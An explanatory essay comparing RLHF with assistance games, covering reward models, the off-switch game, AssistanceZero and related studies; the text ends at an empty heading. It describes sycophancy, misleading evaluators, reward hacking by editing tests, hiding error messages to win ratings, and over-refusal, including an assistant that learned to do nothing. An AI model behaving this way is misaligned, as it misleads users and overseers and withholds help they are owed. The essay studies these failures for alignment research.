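# Would training AI assistants by assistance games have avoided the failures of RLHF?

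## RLHF, assistance games and the comparison between them

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT starts as a language model, a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Developers then train it to answer requests. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers train the assistant to produce answers that this network scores highly. The assistance game is an alternative design that grew out of research on planning and robotics in the 2010s. It treats the user and the assistant as two players with a shared goal that only the user knows, and scores the assistant on how far the pair gets towards that goal.

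Users and researchers have complained of four failures in particular. Sycophancy is telling users what they believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, as when an assistant praises a loss-making business plan because the user is proud of it. An assistant misleads its evaluators when its work looks better than it is to the people or models who rate it, as when a confident summary of a contract leaves out the penalty clause. Reward hacking is scoring highly on the training signal without doing what the designers meant it to measure, as when a coding assistant asked to make failing tests pass edits the tests instead of the code. Over-refusal is declining harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. Blaming RLHF for these failures implies that some other training method would have done better, and assistance games are an alternative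 defined precisely enough to check whether they would have.

### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described the classic version of RLHF, which OpenAI applied to its language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

The contractors then ranked answers. For each of some 33,000 further prompts a contractor received between four and nine answers and put them in order of preference. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine answers yield 36. With these comparisons the team fitted a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The fit relies on a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model:

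$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(x,B)-r(x,A)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a contractor picks A is 50%. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Fitting adjusts the network to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions. The scores summarise the contractors' choices, so although contractors had instructions to consider truthfulness, an error they failed to notice could not lower an answer's score. The choices were also noisy. Contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training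 data 69.6% of the time.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy, meaning the assistant viewed as a rule for choosing answers, receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score, and the episode ends there. Apart from a term that Ouyang and colleagues added to preserve general language ability, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

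where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the imitation-trained model from the first step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets its size. The penalty is there because $r$ is only an estimate of what people prefer, and a policy that optimises it hard enough will find answers that score well and that people would not like.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic observed this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They fitted two reward models to separate halves of their comparison data, trained a policy on one and checked it with the other. The two scores agreed at first but diverged after about 150,000 training samples. They also found early examples of other failures. Their reward models scored a polished test answer about American elections, which gave the wrong number of electors, much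 higher than an honest admission of ignorance. Some of their policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

The procedure does not represent any particular user's goal. The contractors guessed at the goal from the prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues conceded that their reading could differ from what the user intended. The score for an answer also does not depend on the rest of the conversation. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) objects that answers can each score well and still add up to an incoherent article, and that scoring answers one at a time gives an assistant little reason to ask what the user wants.

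RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. Developers still use RLHF, and it was the last training stage for the model released with *Rufus-Air* (2026). However, people are less directly involved than the name suggests. *Rufus-Air* took prompts from Anthropic's public comparison data but ignored the human preference labels during RLHF, and an existing reward model supplied every score. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a large language model trained on preference data to compare the candidate answers to each prompt. The evaluator in RLHF can therefore be a person or a model that stands in for one. Because RLHF is only one stage of training, a fault in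 a current assistant may come from another stage and is not necessarily evidence against RLHF.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the assistance game its standard form, and researchers still use their title (CIRL for short) as another name for it. They cite a forerunner, the hidden-goal model that Fern and colleagues published in 2014, which treats the person as part of the assistant's environment. In CIRL the person is a player as well. The game consists of:

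- a set of states $S$, the situations that both players can observe (in a chat, the conversation so far);
- two sets of actions, $A^H$ for the human and $A^R$ for the assistant (R for robot);
- a transition rule $T$, which gives the probability of the next state after both have acted;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, one of which, the hidden goal $\theta$, applies in a given game and is visible only to the human;
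- a reward function $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, the same for both players;
- a starting distribution over states and goals, which both players know, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At each step both players act, both receive the same reward, and the state changes. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the quantity that the pair tries to maximise, the expected return over $T$ steps, as

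$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human's policy and $\pi_R$ the assistant's. The human's choices may depend on $\theta$. The assistant's may depend only on what has happened so far. The human's opinion of the assistant appears nowhere in the sum, so a user who wrongly believes that the task went well adds nothing to $J$, unless feeling satisfied is part of what $\theta$ values.

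An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows what it means for the human to be a player. A person wants paperclips and staples, and values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.52$, a slight preference for paperclips. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the robot reads two paperclips as a strong preference and makes 90 more, the total is 92 × 0.52, or 47.84. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.04 on the first two items to send a clearer signal, and gains more than three points overall. An assistant that assumes people always act as they would alone will misread a person who is trying to teach it.

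### With the human model fixed

A user and an assistant cannot agree on a joint strategy before they meet, so a designer usually assumes a fixed strategy for the human and looks for the assistant that does best with it. This assumed strategy, called a human model, gives the probability $\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$ that a person with goal $\theta$ takes action $a^H$ in state $s$.

The game then has only one decision-maker left. Given the state and the goal, the human's next move is a random draw with known probabilities, and the assistant can treat it like a roll of dice. Its expected reward for an action is an average over those draws:

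$$\bar R(s,a^R;\theta)=\sum_{a^H}\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)\,R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$$

The same averaging over human actions gives the probabilities of the next state. The assistant then plans as a single agent in a world with one hidden variable, $\theta$, and the human's actions give evidence about it. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The policy that maximises $J$ against the fixed human model is the assistant's best response. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the reduction to a POMDP to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved that finding the best *pair* of policies also reduces to a POMDP, but there the planner chooses the human's policy too.

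The assistant in a POMDP acts on its belief, a probability for each possible goal, and Bayes' rule updates that belief after every human action:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$$

Suppose a user pastes in a broken function and asks why it fails. The assistant starts out thinking the user is equally likely to want an explanation or working code. Under its human model, users who want an explanation phrase their request this way 90% of the time, and users who want code do so 30% of the time, so its belief that the user wants an explanation rises from 50% to 75%. If both kinds of user actually write this message equally often, it held no information about which one the user wants, and the assistant has grown more confident for no reason. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the update depends on the whole policy the assistant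 attributes to the human, including what the person would have done under other goals. A mismatch between the assumed human model or set of goals and the real ones is a misspecification.

In an assistance game, a clarifying question can be worth asking because the reply gives the assistant a better estimate of what the human wants before it acts. RLHF can be seen as a crude solution to an assistance game in which the human can only compare answers, so on some points the two designs differ only in degree.

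A fixed human model leaves out that people adapt to their assistants. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies players who start without a common language and learn to understand each other over many rounds, with a goal that may change between rounds. In its algorithms, the human changes strategy rarely and the assistant adjusts quickly.

### Two versions of the counterfactual

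The question of what assistance games would have prevented could be about either an assistant that solves the game perfectly or one that a company could have trained.

An *ideal assistance solver* plays the exact best response to a correct human model, and the user's true goal is among the goals it considers. Nobody can build one for open-ended conversation, because no computer can plan exactly in large POMDPs and no one has a correct model of how people write to assistants. A *trained assistance policy* is a neural network that developers train in a simulated assistance game. Both its human model and its judge (the program, test suite or language model that scores the outcome against the hidden goal) are approximate. A trained policy can perform far worse than an ideal solver even in a simple world. Laidlaw and colleagues tested assistants in the block-building game Minecraft, where software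 can compute the reward exactly. They found that assistants trained with PPO, the learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues had used for RLHF, gave almost no help once the goal was hidden.

Distinguishing the ideal solver from the trained policy helps locate the cause of a failure. If the ideal solver would also fail, the cause is the game itself, for example a set of goals that counts flattery as a benefit. If the ideal solver would avoid the failure but the trained policy doesn't, the cause is the human model, the judge or the optimisation, and improving those might remove it. A proof about the ideal solver is therefore weak evidence about a product, and a fault in one trained policy is equally weak evidence against the design.

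### The recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper with a sketch of what the trained policy might look like for a chat assistant. They propose this approach as a replacement for RLHF that would keep the initial training on large amounts of text.

| | RLHF | Recipe of Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The human during training | Contractors, or a model of their preferences | A language model prompted to act as a user with a given task |
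| The user's goal | The evaluator infers it from the prompt | A written task description or a set of tests, hidden from the assistant |
| Source of the reward | A reward model fitted to comparisons | A language model that judges completion of the task, or the tests |
| What earns the reward | A single answer | The conversation as a whole |

The actions are chat messages, and the state is the list of messages so far. Each round of training would begin with a task drawn from a large collection, such as writing a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler and mentioning a legal deadline in it. The simulated user receives this description and opens with a vaguer request. The assistant and the user take turns until the user ends the conversation. The judge then scores the result against the description, and the assistant receives that score as its reward.

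Laidlaw and colleagues expect two benefits. If the assistant is rewarded at the end of a conversation, and the task is too complex to state in one or two messages, it has an incentive to ask questions. It also has less incentive to deceive the simulated user, because doing so would not fool a judge that has the task description and is as capable as the assistant. For coding, they suggest tests that even the user cannot see, so that the assistant is rewarded for finding bugs the user would never have noticed. This departs from the formal game, in which the human knows $\theta$ in full, but it may be more realistic, since people can seldom list everything they need from a program.

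All of this was a proposal for future work. The paper's experiments were in Minecraft, and none trained a language model in the way described.

### Attempts to carry it out

Wu and colleagues had used parts of the recipe before Laidlaw and colleagues described it. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, in simulated conversations. A second language model played a user with an implicit goal, and the reward depended partly on how well the final document, program or solution matched that goal. The rest of the reward, a length penalty and an engagement score, did not refer to the goal. On hard mathematics problems the best version reached 16.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for the same base model prompted to ask questions. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. Wu and colleagues also report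 that conventionally trained models "passively agree with users", which sounds like sycophancy, but this is an impression from participants' comments, not a measurement.

The closest match so far is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers extracted users' intentions from a large public collection of real chats and gave each intention to a simulated user and two judge models, but never to the assistant. Conversations ran for up to five turns, and the reward was the judges' average score for the whole conversation. Only the simulated user varied between conditions. In one condition it was a language model instructed to play a human, and in another it was the same model fine-tuned on what real users wrote.

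Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's average score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they chose this assistant over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one. Laidlaw and colleagues had mentioned fine-tuning on real chats as a possible extra, but in this experiment people preferred the trained assistant only when its simulator had been fine-tuned.

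The study provides less evidence about the four failures, because its participants picked the response they preferred, which is the kind of judgement RLHF already trains on. If a participant had chosen the more flattering draft, that choice would have counted as a success for the assistant that wrote it.

Many more studies of this type have followed. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent on task rewards against a frozen, learned user simulator. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares rewards from an outside judge with rewards from the simulated user's own ratings. Rewarding the agent with the simulated user's ratings makes that user an evaluator again, which restores the incentive to please that Laidlaw and colleagues hoped to remove. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) withholds part of the simulated user's reply during training to test whether agents then serve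 uncommunicative users better, and finds no advantage over training with full replies.

None of this work tests the recipe at the scale of a commercial assistant. Suh and colleagues trained models with at most 3 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the model in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Lambert observes that companies often keep their leading work on these methods to themselves, so a large laboratory may have gone further without publishing it.

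## The case that the choice mattered greatly

The strongest case for assistance games comes from the people who developed them. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the 2016 paper that defined CIRL, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and the 2025 paper on AssistanceZero, led by Cassidy Laidlaw. Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at the same Berkeley research centre, led the 2020 paper *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*.

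Those who think the choice mattered greatly trace the trouble with RLHF to what it rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games "resolve key drawbacks of RLHF", and the first drawback they name is an incentive to deceive. If they are right, more careful contractors and more comparisons would have made some of the four failures rarer without removing their cause.

The older arguments were directed at a different plan from RLHF. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by an author of an early paper on assistance games, describes a plan that researchers discussed before large language models. The plan was to collect a huge record of human behaviour, infer from it a reward function that represents human values, and train an AI to maximise that function. CIRL was a response to the problems with this plan. The arguments therefore apply to RLHF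 only to the extent that RLHF also learns a reward first and then maximises it.

### A reward that the user's opinion cannot change

The argument about deception runs as follows:

1. Training makes an assistant more likely to do whatever earned reward.
2. In RLHF the reward is a prediction of an evaluator's approval, and evaluators sometimes approve of unhelpful answers that have fooled them.
3. In an assistance game the reward is $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends on what happened and on what the user wanted.
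4. So RLHF rewards an assistant for fooling people whenever the trick works, and an assistance game gives it nothing for the trick itself.

Suppose evaluators find the contract summary that leaves out the penalty clause easier to read than one that includes it, and don't check either against the contract. A reward model fitted to their choices might give the summary without the clause 3 points and the other 1, and training would then push the assistant towards leaving such clauses out. But if the user's hidden goal is to learn what it would cost to end the contract early, the summary without the clause scores zero against that goal, however well it reads. The same reasoning applies to sycophancy, since praise for a bad business plan does not help a user whose goal is to avoid losing money.

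For an ideal assistance solver, the third premise is true by definition, so the conclusion is hard to dispute. But it is narrower than it looks, because users' actions also affect the reward, and an assistant could still gain from a user's mistaken belief if it led the user to do something useful. For a trained assistance policy, the argument also requires that the judge be harder to fool than the evaluator it replaces.

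Hadfield-Menell made a broader version of the argument on the podcast AXRP. He said that developers can only optimise what they can measure, so they often settle for shallow measures of value. A company like Facebook, for example, has plenty of data on what users do but no easy way to tell its recommendation system what kinds of content the company wants to promote. In a laboratory, a researcher notices when a system is pursuing the wrong objective and changes it. Assistance games build this correction into the mathematics, so the system expects people to keep revising what they have told it. This is the start of an argument that assistance games would reduce reward hacking, because a system that treats its instructions as evidence about a goal has less reason to exploit their exact wording.

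### Why uncertainty gives an assistant reason to ask

An assistant that doesn't know $\theta$ can act on its current belief $b(\theta)$ or ask first. If it acts now, the best it can expect is

$$V_{\text{act}}=\max_{a}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,R(a;\theta)$$

If it asks a question that the user answers truthfully and completely, at a cost $c$ in time and annoyance, it can expect

$$V_{\text{ask}}=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\max_{a}R(a;\theta)-c$$

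Before the cost, asking is never worse than acting, because the assistant picks its action after learning the goal.

In the earlier example of the user who pastes in a broken function, the assistant thinks there is a 75% chance that the user wants an explanation and a 25% chance that they want working code. Suppose the right kind of reply is worth 1, the wrong kind is worth 0, and asking a question first subtracts 0.1. Replying with an explanation is then worth 0.75 on average and asking is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If it were 95% sure, it should reply without asking. With these numbers, asking is better only when the chance of replying wrongly is above 10%.

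RLHF leaves out this calculation when it scores one answer at a time, because the benefit of asking a question comes in a later answer. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that RLHF discourages both questions and hedging. The experiments on clarifying questions test whether trained models behave this way.

Asking about everything would not be helpful either. In an interview with the podcast TalkRL, Shah described a household robot whose only task is to learn its owner's preferences. It first asks what time she eats dinner, later what colour she would paint her house, and then where she would like to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All of these are questions about $\theta$. A robot whose task is to help would not ask the last one, because the answer is very unlikely to change anything it does. In the formulas above, when the same action is best under every goal the assistant considers possible,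 the two values differ only by $c$, and asking is a waste of time.

Russell extends the same reasoning from asking a question to accepting correction. A machine certain of its objective has no reason to let anyone stop it, whereas an unsure machine can learn from a human's attempt to do so. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, he proposed in his 2019 book that assistance games could be the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. *The Off-Switch Game*, which he wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, reduces the idea to a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human, $U$, it does not know. It can act, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or wait and let the human decide. If the human stops it exactly when the action would be harmful, waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is at least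 as good as either alternative.

Suppose an assistant is about to delete a folder of old files. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the user would be glad, which is worth 10, and a 40% chance that the user still needs the files, which is worth −10. Deleting the folder immediately is worth 2 on average, while announcing the plan first so that the user can stop it is worth 6 if the user always answers correctly. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, announcing the plan is worth $6-10e$, which is still better than deleting immediately as long as the user is wrong less than 40% of the time. But if the assistant is certain that the files are useless, it expects to gain nothing by announcing the plan and may lose value if the user wrongly stops it.

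So the incentive to accept correction depends on the assistant being uncertain in the right way, and Hadfield-Menell was cautious about whether anyone could build such a system. He told AXRP that assistance games were "first and foremost" a tool for analysis. He said that calling a current system the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, because existing inference methods cannot track uncertainty about goals well enough for very advanced systems. But he did expect benefits for near-term systems, and the four failures are near-term problems.

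### Planning around answers that have not arrived

Shah's 2020 paper compares two ways to organise a helpful system. In the first, called reward learning, one module works out what the human wants and passes its estimate to a second module, which acts on it. In the second, called assistance, a single policy does both. Shah told TalkRL that the model of assistance was not new, and that his aim had been to explain why he preferred it. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

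1. For some tasks, the best plan includes steps that depend on information the assistant will get only after it has started work.
2. A system that separates learning from acting cannot form such a plan, because the acting module treats the estimate it receives as final.
3. So on those tasks, a policy that both learns and acts can do better.

In the paper's main example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and cannot be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot does not know which. The crust is the same for all three.

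Suppose the right pie is worth 10 if it is ready for dinner and 6 if it is late, a wrong pie is worth 1, and each of the three fillings is equally likely. A robot that has to act on its present estimate picks a filling at random and expects $\tfrac13\times10+\tfrac23\times1=4$. A robot that finishes learning before it starts work waits for Alice, asks her, and serves the right pie late, for 6. The assistive robot plans its question along with its other actions, so it makes the crust now, asks Alice about the filling when she gets home, and serves the right pie on time, for 10.

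Shah said that having the two modules take turns, with ten steps of learning, ten of acting, and so on, does not fix the problem. The paper considered this option because people often suggested it. Because the modules still don't share their plans, an acting module in the pie example whose turn comes before Alice gets home would finish the pie with its best guess instead of waiting for a better estimate.

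The paper also proves that reward learning is a restricted form of assistance. An assistance game is equivalent to a reward-learning problem if it has two phases and the players can do nothing but communicate in the first, for instance through questions and answers. After that phase, the assistant has a probability for each possible $\theta$. In the second phase it maximises expected reward under those probabilities, with no further chance to ask. An assistant in the unrestricted game can do anything a reward learner can, so its best policy is at least as good, and in cases like the pie it is strictly better.

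Removing the restrictions also lets the assistant learn by watching. In Shah's example, a robot loading the dishwasher sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl. A reward learner could watch one whole baking session and help with the next, but could not learn and help in the same session. The person can also teach the assistant on purpose, as in the paperclip example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

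RLHF resembles reward learning, because developers fit the reward model first and then train the assistant against it. Shah denied that an assistant trained this way must have the limits of a reward learner. He distinguished how developers train a system from how the trained system behaves, and said that his paper was about the behaviour. Training on human feedback could produce a system that behaves like the assistive robot, because evaluators who saw the pie-making robot's whole evening would presumably prefer it to the one that guessed. The theorem describes how a good assistant should behave, but it does not prove that RLHF cannot teach that behaviour. It also concerns only optimal agents, and Shah said that the paper set aside how to build them.

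### Solving a large assistance game

That question kept assistance games out of practical use for years. *Human-AI Collaboration*, a post about research on part of the problem, called them "extremely intractable" and said that deep reinforcement learning has trouble learning preferences and coordination at the same time. Exact belief updates also become unmanageable when there are very many possible goals. Shah told TalkRL that there was still room to look for algorithms, but that he did not plan to because he thought other work would have more effect.

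Some of the difficulty will remain. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which Russell co-wrote, gives methods that let a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly approach at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The guarantee holds only if the assistant's behaviour does not influence the human's later goals. The methods' running time also grows with the number of possible goals, which is a problem when those goals are all the essays or programs a user might want.

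Laidlaw and colleagues gave up guarantees and tried to get good results in one large game. They built a simplified version of Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, counting air as one. A human and an assistant can move, place blocks and break them. The hidden goal is a house that only the human can see, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The reward for a step is

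$$R=d(s,\theta)-d(s',\theta)$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current world into the goal house, $s$ is the world before the step and $s'$ the world after it. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

The researchers first trained an assistant alongside a simulated human using PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF. PPO worked well when the target house was visible. When the target was hidden, the assistant did 0.0% of the building, and the simulated human took 203 actions, compared with 200 when building alone.

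The scoring rule helps to explain this. If the assistant is right about a block with probability $p$, placing it earns $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above one half. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so it first learns not to place blocks. To do better, it would have to work out what the human is building, but its only feedback is a noisy total score that includes points from the human's moves. When Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and added a training signal for correct blocks, its contribution rose to 7.2%. They warned that rewarding only the assistant's actions is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

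### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero treats prediction and planning as separate problems. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves in a search tree, which requires knowing what each move leads to and what it is worth. In an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero has to predict them. Its neural network reads the history of the game so far and produces four outputs:

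- a probability for each block type in each cell of the goal house;
- a probability for each action that the human might take next;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a first suggestion for the assistant's own move.

The search uses the first two outputs to fill in what the assistant cannot see. To evaluate a move, it estimates the reward from the predicted house, simulates a likely human response, and continues from there. After a batch of games, training adjusts each output separately. The suggested moves shift towards those the search preferred, and the reward estimates towards the rewards that followed. The predictions of the house and of the human's actions shift towards the true ones, which the simulator can supply even though the assistant did not have them during play. This feedback is much more detailed than PPO's. With PPO, a mistake about the roof has to be inferred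 from the score, while AssistanceZero's training compares the predicted roof with the correct one, block by block. An extra training term keeps the network from adjusting too much to the most recent houses.

Paired with the same simulated human with which PPO had failed, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well when the researchers turned off search after training and used only the network's suggested moves, so the improvement does not come from extra computation during play.

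### The comparison with other assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on the early stages of training a language model. The "pretrained" assistant was trained on 10,000 simulated games, with the goal removed, to predict a human builder's next action. The "supervised" assistant was the pretrained one, trained further to imitate a human expert who had helped other players. All three assistants worked on houses that were new to them, with a more realistic simulated human that combined planning with imitation of real players.

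| Condition | Actions by the simulated human | Share of house built by assistant | Share of house completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human alone | 245 | – | 90.0% |
| Pretrained assistant | 240 | 2.3% | 89.8% |
| Supervised assistant | 241 | 2.9% | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% | 92.6% |

With AssistanceZero the simulated human needed 27% fewer actions than it did alone. The supervised assistant saved it less than 2%.

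Laidlaw and colleagues found similar results in a study with sixteen people, each given a different house to build. Participants built their house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the supervised assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert who, like the assistants, couldn't see the plan. They rated the supervised assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several liked how it responded to corrections. In one game it had built the walls one block too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The theory predicts this behaviour, because breaking a block gives the assistant evidence about the goal as well as repairing the mistake.

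The experiment is good evidence that a trained assistance policy can work with an enormous number of goals, which many researchers had doubted. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat the alternatives. The supervised assistant was trained to imitate only nine recorded games of expert help and received no reward, while AssistanceZero was trained in simulation with the exact reward. Some of the gap between them may come from that difference in training rather than from the hidden goal.

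The comparison also lacked an RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF for language models compares single responses, and that no one could say whether one step to the left is more helpful than one step up. They add that supervised training alone often comes close to RLHF in language models. Both points are reasonable, but people can also compare longer stretches of behaviour. Shah described to TalkRL feedback in which a person watches videos of two agents and picks the better one. An assistant trained on such comparisons of whole building sessions would have been a closer test of the claim about RLHF.

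The experiment also didn't measure any of the four failures. Software computed the reward from the blocks themselves, so training involved no evaluator to mislead and no flawed measure to exploit, and an assistant that can only move, place and break blocks can't flatter anyone. The closest parallel is the PPO assistant, which learned to do nothing because that was safer than helping. This loosely resembles over-refusal, and it arose from training on an assistance game with a correct reward.

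## The case that the choice mattered little

The arguments that the choice mattered little come mostly from people who have worked on assistance games. Some hold that RLHF already roughly solves an assistance game. Others doubt that any training objective can determine how a neural network reasons, or that assistance games were ever practical.

### RLHF as a kind of assistance game

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, write that RLHF can be seen as "an algorithm for solving assistance games". They study a version of the game in which neither player has to see everything that happens, and they fit RLHF into it as follows:

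- The shared reward represents the human's preferences.
- The assistant produces pairs of trajectories, meaning records of behaviour from start to finish. In a chat, a trajectory can be a single answer.
- The human observes each pair and has one binary action, which is to pick the first trajectory or the second.
- The assistant observes these choices, estimates the reward from them and adopts the policy that scores highest on the estimate.

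The definition of an assistance game allows for a human who can do as little as the one in RLHF. On this reading, RLHF is itself an assistance game, and comparing the two means comparing one kind of assistance game with the others.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the point to many other kinds of feedback. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options $C$. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into robot behaviour, and the person tends to choose options that lead to higher reward $r$:

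$$P(c^*\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c\in C}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

Here $c^*$ is the option the person chose and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose well, with $\beta=0$ meaning they choose at random. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone. Switching it off corresponds to the robot stopping where it stands, and leaving it alone corresponds to the robot carrying on, so the robot can infer that what it was about to do was worse than stopping. Similarly, if a carpet is pristine even though people could have reached the door faster by crossing it, the robot can infer that they would rather it went around the carpet.

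When a person compares two answers, $C$ contains those answers and $\psi$ leaves them unchanged. With $\beta=1$, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry formula that Ouyang and colleagues used to fit their reward model. So RLHF does have a model of the human, and fitting the reward model is a way of inferring a hidden goal from what people do.

Jeon and colleagues also simulated a robot that could pick the kind of feedback that would teach it most. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for refining its estimate. OpenAI's contractors also gave demonstrations first, by writing answers, and comparisons later. The match is loose, because OpenAI used the written answers to train the assistant directly rather than to estimate a reward. But it suggests that RLHF is a sensible approximation,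 and if so, its failures may come from details that developers can improve without replacing it.

The best reply is that the details matter, because an algorithm for solving assistance games may not solve them well. PPO is one such algorithm, and in Minecraft it built none of the house. RLHF is another, and it leaves out several things that an ideal assistance solver would use.

One of them is uncertainty about the reward function. In the framework of Jeon and colleagues, each choice should update the probability of every possible reward function. This is often intractable, so researchers commonly compute only the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely. An assistant trained on that function has no record of how many others fit almost as well.

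RLHF also usually ignores what the evaluator could not see. Emmons and colleagues give an example in which an assistant tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs run on a graphics processor. The installation works half the time. Logging is off by default, but the assistant can switch it on to show the human whether the installation worked. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does better to skip it and get 0. With a log, the human runs it only after a successful installation, and the expected value is 0.5. In the best pair of strategies, the assistant therefore switches logging on, which reveals any error. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which RLHF gave an assistant an incentive to hide error messages because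 evaluators then rated it more highly.

The two results are compatible, because RLHF is only one way of playing an assistance game. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that people want software that works and a 10% chance that they only want a log without errors. Two installations have failed, and in one of them the assistant hid the error. Evaluators who see only the logs choose the clean one 95% of the time, whichever of the two they want. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the clean log almost three points higher. But an assistant that knew what the evaluators could see would learn nothing from their choices about which they want. It would still be 90% sure that people want working software, which hiding the error does not give them.

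RLHF also throws away the information in how people choose to respond. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, a person could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. When every correction led through lava, the person switched it off. A robot that considered why the person had not corrected it became more confident that lava was bad, and it made better choices in new environments than a robot that considered only the shutdown. Chat users can similarly choose to rephrase a request, edit the answer or give up, but a contractor who can only rank answers provides no such evidence.

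All this narrows the gap between the designs but does not close it. A developer could improve RLHF by giving it a better human model, for instance by recording what each evaluator was able to check, and this would also be a step towards the ideal solver. The argument therefore shows that the two designs have something in common. It does not show that a better approximation of the ideal solver would have had the same failures as RLHF as developers practised it, and the CUDA example is a reason to expect fewer.

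### Training selects behaviour, not reasoning

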